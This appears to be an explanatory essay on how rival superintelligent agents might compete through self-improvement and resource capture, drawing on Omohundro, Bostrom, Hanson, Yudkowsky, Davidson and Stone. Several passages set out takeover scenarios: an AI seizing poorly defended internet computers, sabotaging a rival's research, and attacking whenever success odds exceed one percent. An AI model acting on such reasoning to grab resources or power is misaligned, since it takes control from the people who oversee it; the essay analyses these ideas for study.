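# Competition between superintelligent agents: resource capture, self-improvement and the speed of light

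## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligent agent is an AI system that pursues goals and far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the writing on such agents is about a single one. Economists, philosophers and AI theorists have written a smaller body of work on what would happen if several existed at once, with different goals, and drew on the same matter and energy. They try to work out how much each agent would end up with and how much the competition itself would use up. Nobody has built such an agent or knows whether the first would have rivals, and claims about them rest mostly on arguments from economics, decision theory and physics, with little observation.

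The simplest case has two agents of roughly equal ability in our solar system. Agent A's final goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and agent B's is to make as many paperclips as possible. Each controls some data centres, some factories and a way to launch things into space, and neither can currently destroy the other. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, splits the contest into one for Earth, one for the Sun's energy and one for the galaxy. This case would be the second stage, because nobody has won outright on Earth and nearly everything beyond it is unclaimed, including the Sun, which holds 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass.

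The agents compete only if their goals conflict. For example, a tonne of metal that A uses for computers can't be made into paperclips. If both agents had the same goal, the weaker might even conclude that it should destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists this among the subject's odd cases.

A now has to divide its effort between self-improvement and resource capture. Self-improvement means working on its own software, hardware or successors to become more capable, including at making further improvements. Resource capture means sending machines to take control of asteroids, energy and computing hardware before B does, or to take them from B afterwards. Which of the two would leave A with more in the end?

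Neither agent can send anything faster than light. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so A could hold territory there only through machines that it cannot usefully direct from home. How much could either agent reach under that limit, and how much of that could it keep?

A might also burn a large part of what it owns as fuel so that its probes reach the next star slightly ahead of B's, and B would have the same reason to do so. If the two do not coordinate, would they waste much of what they are competing for?

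### Why agents with such different goals would seek the same things

The standard argument that goals involving pi or paperclips would both lead to conquering asteroids comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

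Such a robot chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. One action open to it, changing its own program, is unusual because it affects every later action. Omohundro said in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better forever. The robot makes the discovery once and benefits in each later game. In the same talk, he explained that agents want resources because more space, time, free energy and matter let them do more towards almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that an agent that acquires resources sooner can use them for longer, and that arriving first lets it keep others from using them. Since most resources are in space, even the chess robot has a reason to be the first to explore any given region.

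The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, preserving one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, saying that A "wants" an asteroid here means that A has good reason to acquire it.

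Even an agent with limited goals can have reasons to acquire resources. Bostrom notes that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to plan its best use. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring equipment to recheck that it had made 32. Bostrom adds that this last example holds only if the agent can acquire the equipment without giving up anything it cares about. However, an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible will not expand, and one with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to become cleverer itself.

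Having a rival strengthens some of these reasons and weakens others. Omohundro claims that agents would make themselves more rational, and he supports this with an example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles indefinitely, and an adversary can profit from every lap. Bostrom answers that an agent which does not expect to meet such an adversary loses little by tolerating some incoherence. That answer works for an agent alone in the world, but it does not help A much, because B is the sort of rival that would look for the flaw.

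The effect of a rival on the pursuit of resources is less clear. Bostrom's main case for unlimited expansion concerns an agent with no serious competitors. Where competitors of similar power exist, he allows that acquiring more may not be worthwhile, for instance because they have already taken everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations among superintelligent agents are poorly understood and may qualify the whole argument. It seems that A and B would each value both ability and resources, other things equal, but the thesis does not establish how they would trade ability against resources or what they would do about each other.

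### What counts as winning

An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead to impose its will on all others. The glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. For A, the relevant circumstance is B. A weapon that would let A dominate every human government gives A no decisive advantage if B built the same weapon last month.

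Such an advantage might produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows. A and B could therefore form a singleton by agreement, without either defeating the other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open.

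The last of the basic terms, technological maturity, is the state in which agents have found nearly all the useful technology that physics allows, so further research gains them little. Bostrom conjectures that civilisation will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics permit, provided that it does not stop trying (see the glossary entry *Technological completion conjecture*). The conjecture sets no date. The economist Robin Hanson uses a related idea in his model of interstellar settlement, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He holds technology fixed because he considers this plausible in the limit, once physical laws are well known and a very wide range of designs is well explored. If A and B both reached that limit, they would gain little from further self-improvement, and their shares would depend on what each already held and what it could still take.

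### How the two routes feed each other

A and B would each both improve themselves and capture resources, because each activity supports the other. An AI needs hardware and energy to do research, and Bostrom notes that more computing power would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer. Self-improvement would in turn help an agent capture resources, since he expects the cost of acquiring matter beyond Earth to fall radically as technology matures. An agent could eventually settle a large part of an uninhabited universe after a single successful launch of a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on.

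How should an agent split its effort, then? Omohundro has a general answer, which he calls the resource balance principle. A rational system shifts resources among its parts until a little more would add the same amount to expected utility (the average value of the outcomes by its own standards, weighted by their probability) wherever it went. Suppose A has a fixed budget of energy and spends *r* on research and *c* on capture. If *U* is its expected utility, and it spends something on each, the best split satisfies

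∂*U*/∂*r* = ∂*U*/∂*c*.

If the left side is larger, research is the bottleneck and A should move energy into it. If the right side is larger, the same is true of capture. Omohundro states the principle for the subsystems of a single machine, but it can also be applied to this choice. In these terms, people who say that self-improvement wins and people who say that capture wins disagree about which side is larger, and at what stage.

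Whether an agent should build or do research first can depend on how much material is available, as an invented example shows. Suppose A and B start with equal stocks of solar collectors, and a stock doubles every twelve months when its owner uses it to build more. B starts building at once. A spends six months on research, building nothing, and then uses a new design that doubles its stock every six months. After one year, each has twice its starting stock. After three years, B has eight times its starting stock and A has thirty-two times. A therefore gains more by doing research first, unless the material runs out too soon. If the solar system had only enough material for three starting stocks, including the two that already exist, A and B would use it all before the end of the first year, and B would hold more. With enough for four, they would finish level. The example also leaves out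 violence, though B is ahead for most of the first year and might use its lead to attack.

A real solar system holds vastly more than four times what two agents on Earth would start with, which favours research in this toy example. But the numbers for research are simply assumed. If A's six months had produced only a ten-percent gain, or if each gain were harder to achieve than the last, the comparison would be quite different.

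Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over quantities of this kind in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest. One was cumulative advantage, or how much earlier wins help a competitor win again. He named another "Grab It First": if seizing and defending a resource costs much less than the resource is worth, whoever seizes it first can gain a further advantage. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added, among other things, recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He also mentioned an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. That act would be both resource capture and self-improvement, since the AI could use the captured computers to improve itself.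 Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools.

### Where the questions came from

The idea behind the self-improvement route comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The question of waste comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. Hanson wrote his 1998 paper partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien settlers. Bostrom, whom Hanson thanks in that paper, later connected the two ideas. In his note on singletons, he lists a breakthrough in AI as one way a singleton could form,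 and gives avoiding Hanson's colonization race as one reason to want a singleton.

Several views have grown out of this work. Yudkowsky is the main source for the view that returns on reinvested intelligence decide the contest, so that the agent which improves itself fastest pulls away from the rest. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's argument. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts more weight on resource capture. It says that the first actor to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star, might gain control of the whole solar system from a small head start. Hanson holds that settlers who do not coordinate would be pushed to spend more and more of what they find on further settlement, and so use up shared resources. *Space races*, a technical paper on fast settlement, contrasts this with a model in which a civilisation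 launches over long distances, in few generations and with limited resources, though it allows that internal competition might change the strategy. Hanson (2008) also says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and Bostrom expects that a singleton, once formed, could prevent the race altogether.

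## The case that self-improvement decides the contest

People who think self-improvement decides the contest expect early holdings to matter little. If agent A did research while agent B claimed more asteroids, they would still bet on A, because its next improvements would come sooner and it could eventually design machines that take the asteroids from B.

The argument starts from Good's machine that designs better machines. Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, an advanced AI research group, wrote that an AI that improves itself "improves the thing that does the improving". She thought this feedback might begin once an AI was better at AI design than the team that had built it, and that a slow transition after that point was possible but fairly unlikely.

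### Why self-improvement might differ from ordinary progress

People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years without any one group getting far ahead of all the others. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky attributed this to the human brain, which does the improving but has hardly changed itself. Human brains invented farming, writing and science, but a modern engineer's brain has the same parts as an early farmer's. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself. It would then do all its later work with a better mind, including the search for more improvements.

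He compared the difference to spending or reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives the same amount, *m*, every year, so the total received after *t* years is *y* = *mt*. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment also earns interest on the interest. The holding then grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and a holding that starts at 1 reaches *e*ᵐᵗ after *t* years. A self-improving AI would similarly reinvest its ability to do research by using it to improve that ability.

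Feedback of this kind can also stop early. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, may speed itself up by 50 percent when it processes its own code, but a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky also mentioned EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, which improved some of its own rules for finding rules and then ran out of improvements. He compared the difference between stalling and accelerating to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles about every 1,155 rounds if each neutron leads on average to 1.0006 more, but halves over the same period if each leads to 0.9994. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate far beyond human speed, because steady progress at a human pace would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate.

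More hardware could carry an AI across that threshold. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave rough numbers for an AI that takes over poorly defended computers. The AI needs fifty years to make the changes it has in mind, and the captured computers give it ten thousand times as much computing power. He guessed that this might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, which would still cut the fifty years to five. So even the main advocate of the self-improvement view thinks an AI could capture resources early and use them to improve itself faster.

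Nobody has observed a machine improving itself in this way, so Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and natural selection produced them without visibly slowing down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that returns to better brain design had not diminished, at least up to the human level. By 2013 he was interpreting the brain-size record more narrowly, as evidence of rising returns to brain size in survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved. He said it did not directly measure how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

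Hanson argued that if changes to the improver matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with them. But the arrival of humans, the start of farming and the start of industry seemed to him to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and only the first involved a new kind of brain. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed things up if past ones had no clear connection with speedups. That seems a fair question, but the history of evolution can't settle it, because natural selection never redesigned itself the way A would.

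*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that each side of the debate over an intelligence explosion write down explicit curves for the return on reinvested intelligence and say which curves it thinks history has ruled out. The shape of the curve matters a great deal when two agents compete.

### What a head start is worth

A very simple model is enough to show why. Let *S* be an agent's capability, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

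d*S*/d*t* = *S*ᵖ.

The exponent *p* sets how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. An agent that becomes four times as capable improves twice as fast if *p* = 1/2, four times as fast if *p* = 1 and sixteen times as fast if *p* = 2. The solutions are

- *S* = (1 + *t*/2)² for *p* = 1/2,
- *S* = *e*ᵗ for *p* = 1,
- *S* = 1/(1 − *t*) for *p* = 2, which holds only until *t* = 1.

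Suppose B follows the same curve as A but starts 0.1 units of time later. The table gives A's capability divided by B's.

| Time since A started | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (B starts) | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 11.00 |

When B starts, A is ahead by 10 or 11 percent whatever the exponent. If *p* = 1/2, the ratio of A's capability to B's then falls towards 1, although the absolute gap keeps growing. If *p* = 1, A stays about 10.5 percent ahead for as long as the growth lasts. If *p* = 2, A reaches 100 at time 0.99, when B is at 1/(1 − 0.89), or about 9. B has made no mistake and is improving faster than ever at that moment, but it is far behind because it is slightly further back on a curve that has become very steep.

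More generally, the ratio shrinks towards 1 for any *p* below 1 and grows without limit for any *p* above 1. The strong form of the view, in which the faster improver pulls away from its rivals, therefore holds only if *p* is above 1 for at least part of the contest. Attempts to measure the returns to AI research give only indirect evidence about this, because they concern human researchers and present systems.

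The model gives less support to the claim that self-improvement must either stall or explode. With *p* = 0.9 growth does neither, since the solution is (1 + *t*/10)¹⁰, which reaches 1,024 at time 10. Steady exponential growth does require *p* to be exactly 1, which sounds like the narrow gap that Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* complained that the bond equation also has no dividing line between fast and slow, since *m* can take any value. Yudkowsky himself did not believe that anyone could predict the real course of events by solving equations like these. He expected bottlenecks, sudden insights and hardware windfalls, and thought that feedback would magnify even small irregularities.

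### How a ceiling turns the lead into a window

Nothing physical grows to infinity, so *S* must stop growing at some point. Suppose it stops at 100 and *p* = 2. A reaches the ceiling at time 0.99 and B reaches it at 1.09, after which they are equally capable. A's advantage is worth something only if A acts before B catches up.

If one unit of time is a year, B is about 37 days behind. A is at least twice as capable as B for about 66 days, and at least ten times as capable for only four. If A could overpower B with a twofold advantage, it would have two months to do so. If it needed a tenfold advantage for a month, it would fail, and B would then catch up.

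A higher ceiling helps A considerably. If capability stops at 10,000 instead of 100, A is at least ten times as capable as B for about forty days. Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits what finite hardware can do and how quickly anyone can assemble more of it, but he argued that these limits wouldn't affect his basic prediction if they were very high compared with human brains. The example supports his view of the size of the lead. It also shows that a very large lead can be short, and that A gains nothing from the lead if it hasn't used it by the time B reaches the same limit.

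### The gap between projects and the length of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom approaches the same problem by comparing how far ahead in time the leading project is of the next with the duration of takeoff, the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

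If the second project is six months behind, the first will finish a week-long takeoff before the second begins, but in a thirty-year takeoff the two will overlap for nearly the whole period. Bostrom expected the gap between projects to resemble the gaps between countries that developed earlier technologies. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the United States did in July 1945, a gap that would be enormous in a fast takeoff but minor in a slow one.

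Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, explains this with two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimization power should rise as the project attracts investment and buys hardware, and rise faster still after a "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. However, the case for a fast takeoff becomes circular if it assumes that the AI will already be improving quickly when the feedback starts.

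The crossover is why he did not limit his conclusion to fast takeoffs. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's fifth chapter, reports that he thought the leading project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slower takeoff. The first project to pass the crossover grows at the faster rate while its rival is still growing at the old one, so its lead in ability widens even if its lead in time stays constant. If this is right, A and B would seldom meet as equals, because whichever came first would usually have stopped the other from becoming superintelligent.

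*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes a related argument from history. Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. At those speeds, thirty years of industrial change would take between three years and less than four months, so a short lead could contain a great deal of progress. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he replaced it with an improved version. His correction is a reason to treat the historical comparison as suggestive at most.

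### Turning ability into control

A's research lead gives it no territory until A uses that lead. A could plan better than B and design better weapons, but the designs would take time to build. Yudkowsky cautioned that a one-week lead might not be enough, even though Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some kinds of self-copying machine could spread across the Earth in two days. Yudkowsky pointed out that a planet full of these machines is not yet under anyone's control. Their owner would also need weapons or surveillance, and the engineering for those might well take longer than a week.

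Fast thinking can make a short lead matter. In another of his examples, several states run software copies of human researchers at ten thousand times human speed. One state finds a way to make its copies think 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before the others do. At the original speed, fifty minutes is roughly a year of research, so its copies get an extra half-year's work done and may find further gains of the same size. This works for problems that the researchers can solve by thinking, but faster thinking does not make particle collisions happen any sooner. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that an AI would still have to test its theories by experiment, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example.

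A could also win by producing things more cheaply. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. In that position, A could outbid B for chips, electricity and rocket launches without attacking anything. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for such a lead, in which AI capability, its use in the real economy and reinvestment reinforce each other until followers can hardly catch up. This route depends on somebody protecting property and enforcing contracts. Without that, A's more efficient production would still give it more machines from each tonne of metal, but B could try to take them.

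A's best use of a brief advantage may be to stop B's research. The summary of *Superintelligence* mentions that the first system might use its intelligence to keep others from challenging it. In the model with *p* = 2, if A sabotages B's computers at time 0.99 and B stays at about 9, A's window never closes. A wouldn't have to destroy B or take any of its asteroids right away, since it could do so later. However, nobody knows how large an advantage such sabotage would need. B can also follow the same reasoning, so it has a reason to strike first while the two are still nearly level.

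Yudkowsky thought that an AI indifferent to human interests would easily choose to take over the universe rather than share its technology and trade. He assigned 1,000 units of utility to taking over and 10 to trading. The numbers are invented, but if A had these preferences and failure would leave it with nothing, it should attack whenever its chance of success was above one percent. Trading would look better only if A was very pessimistic about the attack or placed very little value on the additional 990 units.

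### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson doubted that one agent could keep so much improvement to itself. His main historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that knowing more about modern software would not have saved it, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

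Hanson made the same point with cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one so efficient that it takes over the world, because a city works well when many details fit together. He thought that minds were similar and would improve gradually. Even an AI able to change any part of itself might not know which changes were worth making. He also thought that people who imagine the future tend to forget how much any group depends on others for materials, parts and ideas. A small isolated group may become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and they start far ahead. He found it hardest to believe that an AI's ability could double in about an hour, far less time than rivals need to respond.

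In reply to the Engelbart case, Yudkowsky pointed out that if a group produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its total progress by just 0.5 percent. Engelbart bought his chips and electricity from outside and couldn't redesign his engineers' brains, so little of his progress could compound. An AI that does its own research, writes its own code and runs its own factories would carry out most of the process itself. Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as competitors become more self-sufficient, even if they all start level.

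He added that AIs might find improvements hard to trade. An AI can change its own code fairly easily, but a change that works in one design may be useless in another. In 2008 he pointed out that AI developers hardly ever bought or shared what their programs had learned, and that most new programs learned everything from scratch. This argument is much weaker now, because developers routinely download and adapt models that others have trained, which is close to the kind of trade he thought unlikely.

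Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how far expectations could create a winner. Yudkowsky classified technologies by how steeply they progress. If progress is gradual, no competitor gets far ahead, even if all of them keep secrets. If it is steeper, one competitor can dominate when all keep secrets, but not when they share. If it comes in sudden jumps, one competitor can dominate even after sharing everything up to that point, because its next discovery alone can give it a decisive lead. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second category and AI to the third. Hanson answered that any technology looks like a fight to the finish if people expect their rivals to treat it as one, and that Yudkowsky had yet to give an argument that AI was different.

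Hanson also expected software copies of human brains to come before other advanced AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this now looks less likely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change have outlasted that forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took them up in 2018 and added his own.

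How well the objection applies to A and B depends on who supplies them. Their goals conflict, so A would sell B an improvement only if the payment were worth more to A than the harm of a stronger B, and direct trade might be rare. But if both bought chips from the same human-run factories, both would benefit from each advance at the factories, and A could compound only the part of its progress that it made alone. Once A had its own mines, factories and power supply, it would no longer share those gains with B. A would also have to be willing to rewrite itself, and it might refuse if it feared that its successor would have a different goal.

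## The case that resource capture decides the contest

Suppose A and B have both reached technological maturity, so neither can out-design the other. If A owns nine-tenths of the solar collectors and factories and B owns the rest, A can run nine times as many computers and build nine times as many weapons, and B cannot close the gap with a new discovery.

People who think resource capture decides the contest expect the rivals' technology to converge while their holdings stay unequal. B can steal, buy or independently work out A's designs, because designs are information, but it can't copy an asteroid that A has already turned into machines. On this view, a lead in self-improvement matters mainly because of the resources the leader can capture while it lasts.

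Rivals that catch up in AI technology may still lag in industry. RAND describes one school of thought in which rivals invest and imitate until any early advantage in AI erodes, and the only question is how quickly. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the author's summary of a RAND report with the same title, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose efficiency gains helped close a gap in model capabilities. Such gains do not close a gap in infrastructure. The full report identifies routes to dominance that depend on accumulation and do not require self-improving AI.

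### How one actor could outgrow another

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, developed an economic version of the argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He examined whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. His actors are countries, but the same mathematics applies to A and B.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI automates physical work as well as thinking. An economy could then invest its output in robots and computers, whose labour would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. He adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

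To illustrate the effect he uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. This is the solution of d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², so it has the same form as the growth of capability with *p* = 2, except that output now takes the place of capability. An economy twice as large as another has twice its percentage growth rate.

Suppose A starts with 60 percent of all output and B with 40 percent, and they do not trade. Setting both *k* and total starting output to 1 gives the following.

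| Time | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.50 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% |

B has nearly tripled its output and nobody has taken anything from it, but it now has only 2 percent of the total. Growth must eventually slow, so the final shares depend on how long growth keeps accelerating. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of the total. He thinks output could plausibly double in weeks near the limits of technology.

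The result changes if the actors trade. Economies that trade freely grow more like a single large one, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded among themselves they would outgrow it. An actor therefore needs more than half of all output, and it must refuse trade or accept only trades that preserve its lead. Davidson thinks that leading in AI could lift a country past half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times a quarter is more than everything, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's went from one to three up to eight to three, the share would be a little over 70 percent.)

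When A and B are the only actors, the larger one has more than half of total output. If there are other parties, the largest agent may have less than half. For example, if A had 40 percent, B had 35 and human economies had 25, B and the humans could trade with each other and outgrow A. The humans' choice of partner could then decide which agent pulled ahead, even though they were the smallest party.

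Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and it would recover its old output in less than two doublings, which might seem a small loss if doublings took weeks. A leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

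Davidson is least sure about copying. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader worked hard to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He notes that when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. To stop copying, a leader would have to block spies, hackers and many profitable sales, and a rival could take apart any robot it bought. He thinks a country could do this only through a large and well-coordinated effort. A would find the coordination easier, since it is one agent and has no competing companies trying to sell its technology to B.

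A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to slow once AIs did the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets and a human spy could not join an all-AI team. The commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

A might outgrow B through technology alone if the commenter is right. But if copying stays easy, A's technical lead fades, and how much each agent owns matters more.

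### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Davidson has a second argument that works even if technology spreads. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy, and nearly all of the rest is unclaimed. Suppose a leader produces 90 percent of all economic output because it has better technology than its rivals. When it eventually reaches the limits of technology, its rivals catch up and its share falls. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it still has them after its rivals catch up.

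A ceiling on resources therefore keeps B behind, whereas a ceiling on technology lets it catch up. Once all the resources are claimed, the shares stay fixed unless one agent takes some by force.

This argument does not require A's share of resources to exceed its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether an actor with 60 percent of output could seize over 90 percent of the solar system. It might if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage, but its rivals could foresee this and try to prevent it.

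### Why the Sun might matter more than the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argues in his essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that somebody could win on Earth by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun, where the prize is a Dyson swarm and later "star lifting", the removal of matter from the star to use as fuel. The contest moves to the galaxy only if nobody wins at the Sun either.

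He guesses that the first stage determines about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent, leaving a negligible share for the third. He bases these figures on personal judgement rather than a model.

Stone gives the galaxy so little weight because an actor needs energy to get there. Suppose B puts everything into one mission to Alpha Centauri while A builds a swarm around the Sun. A will soon have far more energy for launching probes than B ever had, and it can interfere with the lasers that push B's ship. Stone concludes that A would reach large numbers of stars sooner, although B left first. He doubts that any actor could beat the rest to most of the galaxy if several each controlled a large part of the Sun's output.

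Stone concedes that this may be a minority view. He reads *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, as implying that races to other star systems are important. He also mentions later work by Moorhouse on how one actor might shut others out of space, which would make the second stage more decisive.

Stone argues that the swarm favours whoever starts first, because its collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. He estimates that after four years the first mover would have about eighty times its original collecting area. A rival would then have to spend 40 billion dollars to match a first mover that had started with 500 million, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time. He also suggests that an owner could place collectors closer to the Sun to shade its rivals' collectors.

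Even a partial swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would be worth having. It would collect 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and nearly twenty billion times the power humanity now uses. Stone's essay gives a figure of 700 million times Earth's energy for a swarm of this size, which matches neither comparison. That figure is about right if the swarm is complete and turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and if "Earth's energy" means the sunlight that reaches Earth.

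### How long a Dyson swarm would take to build

The best-known timetable for resource capture comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. The launches would need energy, so they calculated how quickly machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors.

The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, processing and losses. Half of the planet's mass is suitable for making collectors, and it takes five years to turn mined material into collectors and put them in orbit. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most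 of its mass in the last four years.

The five-year construction time is the delay between mining the material and using the finished collector, and every working collector supplies material for hundreds more during that time. Stone called the five years "essentially the doubling time" in the discussion of his essay, but that can't be right, because 31 years would then allow only about six doublings, and one square kilometre of panels would grow to only about 76.

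A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that the stock of collectors eventually doubles about every eight and a half months. At Mercury's distance, a square metre receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into launching material. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, so each square metre lifts roughly 1,050 kilograms a year. Half of that is usable, and a collector needs about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so each existing square metre produces around 135 new ones a year. The doubling time allows for a five-year delay before new collectors start work. At that rate, the last four years would account for about 98 percent of the mass. Stone's estimate of an eightyfold increase in four years also implies a doubling time of about eight months.

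Such growth is easy to underestimate. A swarm at a thousandth of its final size needs only ten more doublings, which take about seven years. B might see little reason for alarm for most of the project and then have very little time to respond.

The timetable is disputed. Armstrong and Sandberg chose assumptions they considered conservative, and they argue that the details make little difference as long as the feedback works. Stone thinks taking Mercury apart is unlikely and prefers mining asteroids. He also objects that the paper leaves out what it would take to refine material and build infrastructure, though it does set aside nine-tenths of the energy for processing and losses. He estimates that a full swarm would take between twenty and sixty years. When Daniel Kokotajlo asked where those numbers came from, Stone said that he had experimented with the paper's model but that the range was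 only his subjective opinion. The wider literature offers little to check it against. Epoch AI, a research organisation, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but rarely work out how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build.

### What a month's head start is worth

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a much faster schedule. Suppose a colony of machines grows from 10⁹ kilograms to 10²³ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of Mercury. That is a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 46.5 doublings. At one doubling a month, the colony finishes in just under four years. The commenter ignored limits such as how fast the machines can get rid of waste heat.

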